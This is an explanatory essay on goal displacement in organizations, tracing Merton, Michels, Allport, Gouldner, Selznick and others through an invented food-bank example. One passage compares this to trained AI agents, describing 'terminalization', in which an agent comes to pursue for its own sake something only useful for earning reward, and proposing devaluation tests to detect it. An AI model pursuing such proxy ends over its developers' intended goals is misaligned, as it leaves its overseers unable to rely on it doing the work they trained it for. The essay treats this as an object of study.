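# Goal displacement in organizations, compared with means becoming ends in trained AI agents

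## What is goal displacement, and where did the idea come from?

Goal displacement occurs when an organization comes to act as though a means were its purpose. Sociologists have described it in government offices, political parties and charities, where rules, budgets, performance figures or the organization's own survival took the place of the work it was set up to do. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) worry about a similar change in trained software agents, which may keep pursuing something that was useful only for earning reward in training. How closely the two resemble each other depends on whether people in the organization came to value the means or only responded to incentives and the division of work, which is rarely clear from their outward behaviour.

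The founders of a hypothetical food bank want fewer hungry households in their town. Relieving hunger is the end, and sending out food parcels is a means to it. The parcels have instrumental value because they help achieve something else, while a household's having enough to eat has terminal value because it is worth having for its own sake. Nobody at the food bank can easily observe how many households go hungry, so the founders count parcels as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that goal. Some years later, the food bank has displaced its goal. The trustees open every meeting with the count, and the director turns down a cheap scheme to help families claim welfare payments they are owed because it would take two people out of the packing room and lower the figure.

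Suppose the director also lobbies the town council against free school meals because they would reduce demand for parcels. This is means-ends inversion, the extreme case of goal displacement, in which an organization sacrifices its original purpose to what was once its means. Lobbying against the meals harms hungry households, which goes further than neglecting them by turning down the welfare scheme.

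Neither decision shows what the people involved want, and the annual report would show the same rise in parcels in each of the following four cases. The packers may care about the count because parcels are their whole job. They have a subgoal, a part of a larger goal that the organization assigns to one unit or pursues as one step. A volunteer who splits one large parcel into two small ones is gaming the measure, knowingly raising it without advancing the goal it stands for. A trustee who sees the count rise and concludes that hunger has fallen, without noticing that this is an inference, shows what accounting researchers call surrogation, treating a measure as if it were the thing measured. One of the founders may have come to love the sight of loaded vans, and would want them to go out even in a town where everybody had enough to eat. Parcels have acquired terminal value only for that founder.

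Some changes of purpose are not goal displacement. If the trustees tell donors that they have voted to close the warehouse and train unemployed people as cooks, they have changed the goal openly. A manager who sells donated food and keeps the money is corrupt, but still knows what the food was for. Goal succession is also different, because the organization adopts a new goal after the old one is reached or becomes unattainable. The usual example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that fought polio and later took on other diseases. In *Organizations*, an encyclopedia survey of the field, Blau, Perrow and colleagues accept the example but point out that only the foundation's means changed if its goal was research on disease, its own preservation, or the prestige of its top executives. Any end can count as a means to some further end, so anyone who claims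 that displacement has occurred needs to say which goal the organization is supposed to have left.

### Which purpose?

An organization's official goal, such as the purpose stated in its charter, can differ from its operative goal, which is what its decisions actually pursue. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this distinction in 1961, mainly from the case of voluntary general hospitals, and proposed a way to predict operative goals. Depending on its stage of growth and its technology, an organization's most pressing task may be to raise capital, win legitimacy, find skilled people or coordinate them. That task shapes who holds power, and the distribution of power limits which goals the organization can pursue in practice.

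Blau and colleagues summarize a later study by Perrow of one such hospital, in which control passed from trustees to doctors and then to administrators. The hospital's operative goals changed sharply, though its official statements changed only gradually. It moved from serving poor Jewish patients towards serving middle-class Jews and gentiles, did more research relative to teaching, and started programmes that competed with non-Jewish hospitals, something it had previously avoided. The new people in control may have wanted different things, without anyone mistaking a means for an end. A gap between official and operative goals is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of displacement.

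It is also possible that the official goal never guided the organization, in which case it could not have been displaced. OpenStax's *Goals or Outcome Statements*, a chapter of a management textbook, describes official goals as usually ambiguous and aimed at winning acceptance from the groups an organization depends on. The management scholar Steven Kerr (1975) gives an example of how vagueness can be rewarded. American voters, he writes, tend to withhold support from candidates who frankly discuss where the money will come from, and to support those who speak only of official goals.

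Amitai Etzioni, another sociologist, objected more generally in 1960 to measuring organizations by their goals. Goals are ideals, and real organizations have limited money and must spend some of it on keeping themselves going, so nearly all of them look like failures by comparison. The invented food bank pays rent, services its vans and holds fundraising dinners, and people in the town still go hungry, but this doesn't show that anyone has forgotten the aim of reducing hunger. Etzioni preferred a "system model", which judges an organization by how well it meets the various needs it must meet to function. He thought this model avoided certain value judgments.

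The objection seriously weakens the older literature. Blau and colleagues argue that many of its supposed examples of displacement have nothing to do with goals. Some are cases of inflexible or inefficient means that managers should have replaced, and others reflect the researcher's unrealistic standard. They add that many organizations would fall into disorder if every employee felt free to drop the rules and act on a personal reading of the goal. But the system model has a weakness too. If survival counts as one of the needs an organization ought to meet, the model may give a fairly good rating to an organization that has come to exist only to sustain itself. A narrower test, which seems to withstand Etzioni's criticism, is whether the organization protected its means by passing up an option that was within its resources and would have served its purpose better. The rejected welfare scheme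 meets this test, but the example of the food bank's hungry neighbours does not.

Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, argued that intangible goals are the most easily displaced. Staff at the food bank, for example, can see the parcels pile up but can't easily see whether the people who receive them still go hungry, whereas a quarry's staff would notice within days if it stopped producing stone. Intangibility also makes the claim hard to test. An outside researcher can see the goal hardly better than the staff can, and so will tend to find displacement hardest to establish in the organizations where Warner and Havens would expect most of it.

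### From Michels to Merton

The idea of goal displacement is older than the term. In 1911 the German-born sociologist Robert Michels published a study of socialist parties and trade unions. In the version reprinted in *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966), socialists defend organization as the only means to their ends and conclude that it is better to give up democracy where the two conflict. Blau and colleagues regard goal displacement as implicit in his argument.

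The standard formulation comes from a 1940 essay on bureaucracy by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). It describes officials whose devotion moves from the organization's aims to the details of its rules, until "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". This is a stronger claim than the definition at the head of this section, because Merton meant that the officials' sentiments had shifted as well as their conduct. An organization can act as though its rules were its purpose even while everyone in it privately thinks them absurd.

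Merton called the process "familiar" and, in his eleventh footnote, listed people who had noticed it before him. The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt had written of the "heterogony of ends", meaning that acting on one motive leads to experiences that produce new ones. For example, someone goes to an exhibition to please a friend and comes away wanting to buy a painting. Max Weber, the sociologist whose account of bureaucracy Merton was revising, had written of a *Paradoxie der Folgen*, or paradox of consequences, in which the results of people's actions differ from what they intended. Merton also cited Robert MacIver on the transformation of civilization into culture, and the political scientist Harold Lasswell's remark that human beings distinguish themselves by an "infinite capacity" for making ends of their means.

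The footnote presents Weber's paradox and Wundt's principle as instances of one process, but they describe different things. Wundt's principle is about motives, whereas Weber's paradox is about outcomes and can occur without any change in what people want. Later writers on goal displacement have often moved between the two senses without saying so.

The longest part of the footnote is about Gordon Allport, a Harvard psychologist who had analysed what he called the functional autonomy of motives. Merton thought Allport had given the fullest account of the psychological mechanisms but had left out the features of social structure that help to transform motives. Merton's essay described those features, so he called the two accounts complementary and suggested that the idea they converged on might become a conceptual bridge between psychology and sociology.

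### Taking the reason away

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, set out the theory in opposition to psychologists who traced every adult interest back to a few instincts or infant needs. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them for their force, so the remaining tie is "historical, not functional". A sailor may first go to sea to earn a living and still long for it years later, when he is a wealthy banker who no longer needs the wages. Allport found the same pattern in a miser who keeps hoarding long after the poverty that taught him thrift has ended, and in a craftsman who cannot do a careless job even when careful work costs him money.

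Allport's more exact examples come from experiments. Rats that had learned a habit only when driven by hunger often performed it even after eating their fill. In another study, an experimenter irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky solution, and applied it again four days later. A month after the first application, the rats were still making a very large number of cleaning movements, although a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Allport also cited industrial research in which workers sped up under special incentives and kept to the faster pace after the incentives ended.

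All these cases rely on the same procedure, a devaluation test, although Allport had no name for it. An observer removes what made a means worthwhile and watches whether the pursuit continues. At the food bank, for example, the main donor might stop asking for the parcel count, and a reliable survey might show that shopping vouchers would feed more households for the same money. If the staff then switch to vouchers, parcels were only a means to them, but if they fight to keep the parcels, they have some other reason for wanting them.

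A means can outlast its reason without anyone valuing it, so what sustains it remains unclear. The original reason may not have gone entirely. Perhaps other donors still like to see parcels, and the director knows it. Or the behaviour may be habit, which is the natural explanation for the rats and their ears. Allport's behaviourist opponents similarly explained his human cases as responses to cues in the surroundings. On their account, an angler whose past trips had coincided with balmy June weather might feel the urge to fish whenever such weather returned, without any independent motive. Allport replied that this made motives far too passive, because people with a real interest seek out occasions for it, overcome obstacles and hold competing impulses in check.

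A second criticism forced Allport to narrow his theory. William McDougall had asked why, if practice turned means into ends, walking and dressing do not become stronger passions as people perfect them. Allport conceded most of the point. He now held that only skills still being learned, and interests such as art or science that nobody ever completes, supply their own drive. Once a motor skill becomes automatic, it usually goes back to serving other motives. On this amended principle, a clerk who faithfully fills in a form without thinking probably does not value the form for its own sake. Persistence is stronger evidence that people value a means for its own sake when they look for new routes to it after the old one closes, or give up something else they want in order to keep it.

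The same test applies to trained agents. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, developers give an agent a numerical reward for certain results. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it selects an action in each situation. Reward is what the agent receives in a state now, and value is the total reward expected from that state onward. For example, a delivery robot that earns reward only for completed deliveries will learn to visit its charging point. Charging earns no reward, but a full battery has high value because it makes later deliveries possible. This value is only a forecast of reward, so it does not show that the robot prizes a full battery. Terminalization, also called intrinsification, occurs when a trained agent comes to pursue for its own sake something that was only useful for earning reward in training. To look for it, the developers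 could fit a battery that never runs down and see whether the robot still makes detours to the charger. A detour would raise the same doubt as the rats' cleaning movements, since the policy might only be repeating what training had reinforced. Unlike researchers studying a food bank, the developers could then run the trial again from the same starting point, either blocking the usual route or making the robot miss a delivery if it takes the detour.

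## How do rules become ends in themselves?

Merton describes the process in four steps. First, an effective bureaucracy demands reliable responses and strict devotion to regulations. Second, this devotion turns the rules into absolutes, so officials stop seeing them as means to a purpose. Third, officials fail to adapt to special conditions that the people who wrote the rules did not clearly foresee. Fourth, the same elements that make the organization efficient in general make it inefficient in particular cases.

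Suppose the food bank asks every household for proof of address so that nobody collects twice. The rule keeps the shares fair only if volunteers apply it every time, so the director trains them to be strict. After a few years they no longer connect the rule with fair shares. One evening a family whose flat has burned down arrives without papers, and the volunteers send them away. The rule may still feed more hungry people over a year than letting each volunteer decide, so one harsh refusal is weak evidence that the food bank has forgotten its aim.

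Merton's argument depends most on the claim that devotion makes rules absolute. To support it, he compares organizations to engineers, who make the supports of a bridge stronger than the expected load requires. Organizations, he argues, likewise instil a stronger sense of duty than the work technically needs. At the food bank, someone with only a mild preference for following the rule would abandon it on a wet evening when faced with a person in tears at the table. But the emphasis on discipline that provides this margin of safety also shifts officials' devotion from aims to rules.

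Organizations plausibly instil more discipline than they need, but it is less clear why the surplus feeling should attach to the rules. Stronger devotion might equally have made the volunteers more committed to feeding the hungry. Perhaps the reason is that supervisors check every day that staff follow the rules and seldom check whether the rules serve the aim. This part of the argument was still a conjecture, since Merton measured neither devotion to the rules nor devotion to the aim. Near the end of the essay, he calls for a detailed study of how people come to attach emotion to bureaucratic codes.

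### The chickens and the pilot

Merton explains why officials fail in unforeseen cases with the economist Thorstein Veblen's phrase "trained incapacity", which refers to abilities that become blind spots when circumstances change. The critic Kenneth Burke had illustrated the idea with chickens that learn to take the sound of a bell as a signal for food and are later called to slaughter by the same bell. The training worked as intended, but the chickens could not tell that conditions had changed. Trained software agents can fail in a similar way.

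The chickens have not displaced a goal, however, because they still run towards the bell to get food. A clerk who applies the usual procedure to an unusual case without noticing the difference makes the same mistake, and may care a great deal about the client. Merton does not separate trained incapacity from displaced feeling, but they predict different reactions when somebody points out what is unusual about the case. A clerk who had missed it will want to handle the case differently, while one who treats the rule as absolute will see no reason to.

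Merton's best-known example concerns Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen. The Department of Labor ruled that he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years, because Byrd's expedition had taken him out of the country. Yet he had sailed under the American flag, as a member of an American expedition, to a base called Little America in a region the United States had some claim to. The naturalization bureau said it could not assume Little America was American soil, because that would intrude on international questions outside its authority.

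Merton presents the ruling as an extreme product of goal displacement. His evidence is a 1931 newspaper report, which gives the bureau's decision and its reason but does not describe the officials' feelings. The reason is respectable, because a clerk who declared part of Antarctica American to help a deserving pilot would have been making foreign policy. The officials may have revered the residence rule, feared a reprimand, or thought that only a higher authority could make an exception. The case illustrates Merton's fourth step well, because a generally useful rule produced an absurd result, but it provides very little evidence of what anyone valued.

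### Careers, colleagues and sacred procedures

Merton also traced much of the strength of officials' feelings about discipline to the way bureaucracies organize careers. Pensions, regular pay rises and promotion by seniority let officials who conform plan their whole working lives. These incentives make conformity more likely, but they also make officials timid and too concerned with the letter of the regulations.

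Promotion by seniority also reduces competition among colleagues, who develop a sense of common destiny and may defend one another against clients and elected superiors. Merton cites A. Lawrence Lowell's account of English government, in which officials who felt slighted by a newly elected superior withheld information and let him blunder. If he tried to dominate them, they might bring him more documents than he could read or even sign.

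One objection to both arguments is that these officials are looking after themselves. Somebody who follows rules to protect a pension still treats the rules as a means. Merton accepted that vested interests explain part of the resistance to change, but thought that pride of craft perhaps explained more. Officials identify emotionally with their way of life and resist changes to their routines, at least when they feel that others have imposed the changes. Merton found the same pride among pickpockets, who delighted in picking the left front trouser pocket despite the risk. Their willingness to accept danger for a technique is better evidence that they valued it as an end than anything in the Balchen case. But the feat also brought prestige among other thieves, so they may have valued it partly as a means to that reward.

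Merton called the last stage of this attachment "sanctification". Procedures introduced for technical reasons acquire moral authority, and officials come to see breaking them as wrong rather than merely inefficient. If one volunteer at the food bank waved the burned-out family through, the others might accuse that volunteer of favouritism. Merton thought such resentment was useful to a bureaucracy because it protects impersonal treatment from people who would rather help their friends. Moral feeling about a rule can therefore serve the rule's purpose, even in someone who never thinks about that purpose.

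Outsiders can also misread officials' motives. Merton quotes unemployed men at an employment exchange in Greenwich who found the clerks harsh and superior. In a footnote he adds that E. W. Bakke, the researcher who recorded these complaints, saw little sign of harshness or superiority. Bakke thought the clerks were too rushed for pleasantries.

### Who gains from a rule?

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner gave a different account of rules in a 1954 study of a gypsum plant, where they multiplied because a new manager wanted control. Nobody had to become attached to the rules for this to happen. Under the previous manager, known as Old Doug, the plant had few rules and seldom enforced them. After Old Doug died in 1948, his successor, Peel, introduced new rules, formal discipline and closer supervision. He also ended the practice of letting injured workers recuperate in the sample room.

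Gouldner distinguished three patterns of bureaucracy by whose interests the rules served. Adler and Borys (1996) give examples of each in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*. Safety rules are part of representative bureaucracy because they serve both managers and workers. A ban on taking company property for personal use is punishment-centred because it gives one side grounds to punish the other. In mock bureaucracy, both sides ignore the rule, as they did with no-smoking rules in the 1950s. Workers can also impose punishment-centred rules on reluctant managers, as Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy* points out.

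In this scheme, people keep or ignore a rule according to what it does for them. In *The Unbureaucratic Personality*, DeHart-Davis recounts how Gouldner's foremen readily blamed the written rules for orders that their workers resisted. She also describes research by Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno on police officers, teachers and counsellors, who bent rules for clients they thought deserving and applied them rigidly to those they thought undeserving. A client who met only the rigid treatment might mistake the official for one of Merton's ritualists, when the official was using the rule to punish. The French sociologist Michel Crozier went further in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, where he begins his analysis with the distribution of power and the bargaining between groups.

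People can also approve of rules because they are helpful. Adler and Borys review studies that link written procedures to stress and alienation among some employees, such as social service workers, and to greater job satisfaction among others, such as forest rangers. They propose that the effect depends on whether a procedure helps people master their tasks or coerces them into effort and obedience. A ranger who likes a clear procedure may value it only because it helps.

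Peter Blau disputed Merton's psychology more directly in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), tracing ritualism to insecurity rather than to excessive identification with rules. Blau argued that officials who feel unsure of their standing with superiors and colleagues cling to the regulations because nobody can easily fault them for it. This reverses part of Merton's argument, in which a secure career helps make officials rigid. If Blau was right, more security should make them more flexible.

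Blau also saw why an organization might want strict rules. DeHart-Davis summarizes his account of receptionists at a state employment agency who let jobless clients return sooner than the rules allowed. The receptionists felt they were helping, and their supervisors tolerated the practice because it raised morale. But the earlier appointments brought in too many clients for the department, and some receptionists treated clients unequally, sometimes by race. The department head clarified the procedure and eventually removed the receptionists' discretion. He was defending fair treatment, though the change might have looked like red tape to a client waiting for an appointment.

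### Looking for the bureaucratic personality

In 1971 the American sociologist Melvin Kohn found that men in bureaucratic organizations were more intellectually flexible, more open to new experience and more self-directed than men in other workplaces, as Matheson (2007) reports in *In Praise of Bureaucracy*. Kohn used interviews from a national study of more than 3,000 men, archived as Kohn and Schooler's *Survey of Men Employed in Civilian Occupations in the United States, 1964* (1994). The differences were small, but they went against Merton's account, which suggests that bureaucracies make their staff more rigid by teaching them to love rules.

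Racko (2015), in *Values of Bureaucratic Work*, found a similar pattern in Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway and France. The study compared 582 senior managers employed in organizations of at least ten people with 93 self-employed managers. The questionnaire measured several values, partly by asking people how much they resembled someone who thinks it important to follow rules and do as they are told. The employed managers valued conformity, security and tradition less than the self-employed did, and those with longer service valued them even less. Following Kohn, Racko suggests that employees have less reason to fear anything new when their organization protects them from arbitrary interference. That explanation fits Blau's view of insecurity better than Merton's view of careers.

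Racko's effects were also fairly small, though larger than Kohn's, and the self-employed group was not large. Senior managers are an odd sample for testing Merton's theory, since they often write the rules and may have been promoted for being flexible. The clerks who dealt with Balchen's application might have answered the questionnaire quite differently.

Bozeman and Rainey (1998), in *Organizational Rules and the Bureaucratic Personality*, surveyed managers in many public and private organizations by mail to test whether wanting more rules depended on the manager's personality or on the organization. Wanting more rules was related both to personal characteristics, such as alienation, and to organizational ones, such as the number of records kept. Managers in private organizations, mostly business firms, were more likely than public managers to want more rules, contrary to the usual picture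 of government. But wanting more rules is a poor measure of valuing rules for their own sake, because a manager in a disorderly firm may have good practical reasons for wanting some procedures.

DeHart-Davis compares the bureaucratic personality to Sasquatch, the legendary ape-man, because several studies had failed to find it in significant numbers. She looked for the opposite type, employees willing to bend rules, by surveying the staff of four cities in the American Midwest in 2005 and 2006. She received 645 replies, a response rate of 49 per cent. She scored their answers to nine questions about bending rules on a scale from 0 to 27, and the average was about 12. Nonconformity had the strongest association with higher scores. People who liked taking risks at work also scored higher, as did people who saw more red tape, meaning burdensome procedures that harmed the city's performance,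 although that link was weaker.

DeHart-Davis found that employees with a strong commitment to public service were slightly less willing to bend rules for the public's benefit, although the result was only marginally significant. She had expected the opposite. One explanation she offers is that committed public servants have absorbed an ethic of applying rules consistently so that everyone is treated equally. If so, devotion to rules and devotion to their purpose can grow together, whereas Merton describes feeling as moving from the purpose to the rules.

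Her 90 interviews show how varied the motives were. One foreman secretly filled potholes in streets the city was not supposed to maintain, because he wanted the town to look better. A public works secretary said she liked rules because they were part of her and gave her structure, balance and order. The secretary comes closer than anyone in the surveys to valuing rules for their own sake, though she also mentions what they do for her.

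### Changed values, selection or fear?

The secretary may have loved order before she worked for the city. If so, the city hired someone whose tastes already suited the job, and the job did not displace her goals. Merton left open how much bureaucracies change people's personalities and how much they select people with certain personalities.

There are good reasons to expect some selection. Silver and Spilerman (1990) argue that people enter, and succeed in, occupations that reward their type of character. The economist Anthony Downs thought a fast-growing organization attracts ambitious "climbers", but "conservers", who want to protect what they have, dominate it once growth slows (Kling, *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations*). Matheson, who worked in the Australian Public Service in the 1980s, reports that job security was the main reason people gave for joining it. Recruits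 who scored well on the entrance test were more likely to leave early.

People can want security without valuing rules for their own sake. Matheson remembers colleagues gathering round a thermometer during a heatwave to see whether the office had reached the temperature at which safety rules excused them from work. They cared about the rule only because they wanted to go home.

Jobs also change people. Kohn and Schooler, in *Occupational Experience and Psychological Functioning*, concluded that the complexity of a man's work affects his psychological functioning much more than the reverse. Their later study, *Job Conditions and Personality* (1982), followed people over time and again found that job conditions affect personality. This supports Merton's premise that an organization can alter the people in it. But the condition that mattered in this research was how much the work let people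 think and decide for themselves. A routine, closely supervised job might therefore make a clerk more rigid even if bureaucracies in general do not.

Fear of blame is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is also mixed. The link between taking risks and bending rules suggests that caution keeps some people obedient. DeHart-Davis expected employees to be less willing to bend rules where superiors made most of the decisions, partly because they would fear the consequences, but she found that they were more willing. Strict control may provoke rebellion as well as fear, and people may express attitudes in an anonymous questionnaire that they would not act on in front of their supervisors.

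Nextgov's *Federal employees shouldn't be slaves to rules* (2010) describes staff who said a rule required something but could not point to the rule when asked. Nearly all of the roughly 70 senior managers in a class said they had encountered this. An imaginary rule may protect someone from blame or provide an excuse for doing less, though some staff may have believed the rule existed. The column also offers an explanation based on management scholar Henry Mintzberg's view that rules specify a minimum standard. When there are many rules, employees may conclude that following them is the entire job. Employees who think this have misunderstood their task, but they have not necessarily become attached to the rules.

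Changed values have the weakest support of the three as a general explanation of rule-following. Kohn and Racko found bureaucratic staff to be, if anything, less attached to conformity than other people, and other motives could explain the cases Merton describes. Selection and insecurity are more plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

A devaluation test could help separate these explanations. The food bank's director could promise in writing that nobody will be punished for making a reasonable exception, explain that helping unusual cases is part of the job, and wait for the next family without papers. Volunteers who had obeyed out of fear, or who had thought checking papers was their whole job, should now hand over a parcel. A volunteer who understood all this but still refused, and campaigned to restore the old rule, would resemble the official Merton had in mind. The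 director could then put the same case to new recruits to see whether people arrive with that attitude or acquire it at the food bank.

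## How does an organization's own survival become its purpose?

Almost thirty years before Merton, Robert Michels argued that people can come to protect a whole organization at the expense of its aims. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party (SPD). It was the world's first socialist party with a million members, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party had promised to replace the existing state with a fundamentally different one. Michels, an active member from 1902 to 1907, came to think its leaders cared most about keeping the party intact.

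Michels chose a revolutionary party because he thought it was the hardest test of his theory. A few people dominate conservative parties too, but those parties believe in rule by a few. Michels reasons in *Oligarchical Tendencies of Working-Class Organizations* that if a few people also dominate revolutionary parties, which oppose such rule on principle, the tendency must be present in every organization that pursues definite ends.

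### From delegates to dependants

Michels's argument starts with an organization's size. Ten thousand members cannot meet regularly in one place, hear a speaker (Michels was writing before loudspeakers were common) or look into every dispute themselves, so they appoint delegates. At first they try to keep the delegates under tight control. Michels describes a league of Italian farm workers whose chief needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected, and whose representative needed written authority signed by every member before negotiating wages. Some early English trade unions chose their delegates by rotation or by lot.

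These methods stop working as an organization's work becomes more complicated. A delegate who must understand labour law and speak well in public can't be picked at random or do the job after a day in the factory. In the SPD's early years, its local agents kept their ordinary occupations and received little or no pay. Full-time politicians later replaced most of them, and from 1906 a party school in Berlin trained people for the work. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were already established employees of the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as they finished, and 40 had to return to manual work. Michels noticed that those who returned tended to resent it.

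Paid officials depend on the party for their living. Michels wrote that losing their positions would be "a financial disaster" for them (quoted in Tolbert and Hiatt, *On Organizations and Oligarchies*). Other people depended on the SPD less directly. The state refused to employ party members, and private employers often dismissed politically active workers. Some of these workers opened pubs or tobacco shops and relied on their comrades for custom.

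In the last step, the party avoids anything that might endanger it. Michels describes this in the chapter "The Conservative Basis of Organization", which appears in Swedish in Olofsson, Michels and Lukács's *Robert Michels teori om byråkratisering av arbetarorganisationer*. After half a century of work, the movement had organized three million workers, filled its treasuries and built a bureaucracy that rivalled the state's in punctuality and obedience. A daring tactic would risk all of this, because the government might dissolve the party. Its leaders therefore rejected the general strike and disowned agitation against the military, although they kept using revolutionary language. At this point, Michels concludes, the organization has turned from a means into an end. Arrangements meant to keep the party running, such as rank, discretion and the obedience of members, now matter more than what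 the party produces.

The same chapter describes another way the party lost its principles. The SPD had sought growth as a means of winning power for socialism, but growth became a reason to say less about socialism. The party wanted as many votes and members as possible, and every loss damaged its prestige. Officials smoothed over arguments about doctrine because they might put off new supporters. The party came to treat its opponents as competitors for the same voters, and told farmers, for example, that it was a better friend to them than the landowners' party was.

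### What were the leaders protecting?

Michels gives three reasons for the leaders' caution. One is self-interest, since thousands of respectable family men feared for their salaries. For them the party was a means to a wage. Another is love for something they had spent decades building, which Michels calls unjustified sentimentality. Of the three, only this love gives the party terminal value, meaning that the leaders valued it for its own sake.

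The third reason is that the leaders could see their organization was a feeble miniature of the state and would almost certainly lose a direct confrontation. A revolutionary who believed this might protect the party for years, planning to use it when conditions improved, and the party would still be a means to revolution. Michels recognized this difficulty and remarked that when people excuse inaction by saying they are saving their energy for later, nobody can check the claim.

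One of Michels's examples comes close to resolving this difficulty. In 1895 Friedrich Engels recommended legal tactics over insurrection in a preface to a work by Marx. The socialist writer Karl Kautsky later made public a letter in which Engels said the text had suffered from the timidity of friends in Berlin, who were worried about a proposed law against subversion. Michels concluded that Engels had gone against his theoretical convictions out of love for the party. Such a sacrifice suggests real attachment, but if Engels expected the party to carry out his theory one day, he also had good reason to keep it legal.

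The First World War seemed to provide a more decisive test. In August 1914 the SPD's deputies voted to fund Germany's war, despite years of declarations against militarism. In a chapter on the war, Michels wrote that the party "gradually becomes an end-in-itself" and so cannot resist a determined state. Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* explains Michels's reasoning: socialist parties depended on their nations for their existence, so they could not oppose them without endangering themselves. Yet in the 1925 German edition, Michels described a different argument within the party, that defeat would bring mass poverty and unemployment, so German workers needed Germany to win. He called this argument economically unassailable. If the deputies believed it, they may have voted for the war to protect the workers rather than the party.

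Drochon reports later research suggesting that the rank and file wanted better living conditions more than they wanted a revolution. If so, the leaders who gave up revolutionary tactics were following their members, and the goal they abandoned was mainly one written in the programme and held by intellectuals such as Michels. His experience may also have misled him. The small branch he knew best, in the university town of Marburg, consisted largely of artisans, and its printing workers tended to defer to educated men. Michels's mentor Max Weber had warned him in a letter of December 1910 that workers in the big cities were more defiant.

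Weber also disputed the claim that power always makes people conservative, citing the Jacobins of the French Revolution as a counterexample. Michels had combined the idea that a few people come to control every organization with the idea that whoever controls it will put its survival first, and Weber's objection separates them. A small group of leaders might remain fanatically devoted to the cause, and a fully democratic membership might vote for caution. The political scientist Juan Linz, in the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*, counts ten different things that Michels called oligarchy, and goal displacement is only one of them.

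### The printers' exception

The best-known exception to Michels's claim that a few leaders come to control an organization is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. *Union Democracy* (1956), by the sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes how two lasting factions competed for office in the union and its leaders lost elections fairly often. Members elected their leaders directly and could force a referendum on an issue. Printers also worked odd hours, which led them to socialize with one another and talk about union politics.

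The union's officials earned little more than the printers they represented. This weakens the third step in Michels's argument, because an official who lost an election could return to the trade without financial ruin. Tolbert and Hiatt point out that research on worker-owned cooperatives also links members' control to small differences in pay. But they add that nobody can separate the effect of pay in the printers' union from the effects of its other unusual features. The study also did not directly test the second idea, since a union with lively elections may give its own survival as much priority as a union with none.

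Michels chose revolutionary parties as a hard test of his theory because their members believed in equality. Linz argues that they were also an easy test in one respect. A worker who had become a party official would find it painful to go back to the factory, whereas a lawyer who lost a seat in parliament could go back to practising law. Michels may therefore have discovered something about organizations whose leaders have a lot to lose, which is a narrower claim than his "iron law" of oligarchy.

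Professional leaders do not always make an organization more cautious. J. Craig Jenkins described in 1977 how the staff of the National Council of Churches, an American federation of Protestant and Orthodox churches, moved it towards more radical goals. Tolbert and Hiatt cite this study in a review of the long dispute over whether paid leaders make social movements more cautious. They also cite Suzanne Staggenborg's finding that professional leadership could make a movement more conservative but also keep it from collapsing. A movement may achieve more by being cautious if that keeps it funded for many more years.

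Takeovers of large companies provide a rough way to separate managers' attachment to the organization from their attachment to a salary. Top managers may resist a takeover because they expect to lose their jobs. Some boards therefore promise them a "golden parachute", a generous payment if they have to leave. One justification is that managers will then have no personal reason to block a deal that benefits shareholders. This is close to a devaluation test, because a manager who will be rich either way and still fights the takeover wants something other than the money, although it might be power or prestige rather than the company's survival.

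### Winning support by giving way

An organization can also change its goals while trying to win over people who could harm it. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the South. The agency's leaders said they would work through local institutions instead of imposing plans from Washington. They handed much of the farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which were closely allied with the more prosperous white farmers.

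Selznick called this process co-optation, in which an organization protects itself by bringing outsiders into its leadership or policymaking. Sometimes the outsiders share responsibility but not power, as when an agency sets up a local committee to make its decisions look popular. In the Tennessee Valley, however, the colleges and their allies gained real influence. The Authority bought less land around its reservoirs than it first planned, so private owners profited as the shoreline rose in value. It sided against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers and conserve soil, and its farm programme largely bypassed the black colleges.

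In return, the Authority gained powerful local allies at a time when private electricity companies wanted to stop it from selling power. Whether this was goal displacement depends on how the leaders ranked their aims. If they cared most about dams and electricity, they gave up part of the farm programme to protect those aims. The case for goal displacement is stronger for someone who thinks the Authority's main purpose was to help the valley's poorest people. In either case, nobody had to change their values, because the agriculturalists who came in already wanted what they later got.

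Selznick's explanation relies heavily on the agency's need for security. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis, emphasizes conflicts within the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and ruthless domination. On this view, the policies changed because some groups defeated others. The same concessions could result from a threatened agency seeking support or from a faction winning control of it, and the people who lost out would have found it hard to tell which had happened.

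### When the cause has gone

An organization that gives up part of its programme can still pursue the rest, but the Townsend movement's whole cause faded. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed that the government pay 200 dollars a month to every American over sixty who gave up work and spent the money within the month. Millions supported the idea during the Depression. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, the economy eventually recovered, and the movement lost most of its members.

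The organization carried on, however. In a study of its decline, Sheldon Messinger (1955) described leaders selling goods such as vitamin pills to raise money, while local clubs held card parties and dances. He argued that leaders in this position turn from pursuing the movement's values to maintaining its structure, even when the original mission suffers. The Townsend leaders could have defended these activities as a way to keep the clubs alive until the public took an interest in the plan again, but that defense becomes less convincing as the years pass and the clubs spend more of their time on social events.

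Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson's *Incentive Systems* (1961) explains how survival can become an organization's purpose without anyone becoming attached to the organization. They distinguished three kinds of reward that organizations can offer for taking part. Material rewards are wages and other things worth money. Solidary rewards come from company, status and enjoyment, and purposive rewards come from helping a cause. Executives have to keep enough people contributing, so when one kind of reward runs short they look for another. The Townsend clubs, for example, could still offer members social evenings when there was little hope left of a pension plan.

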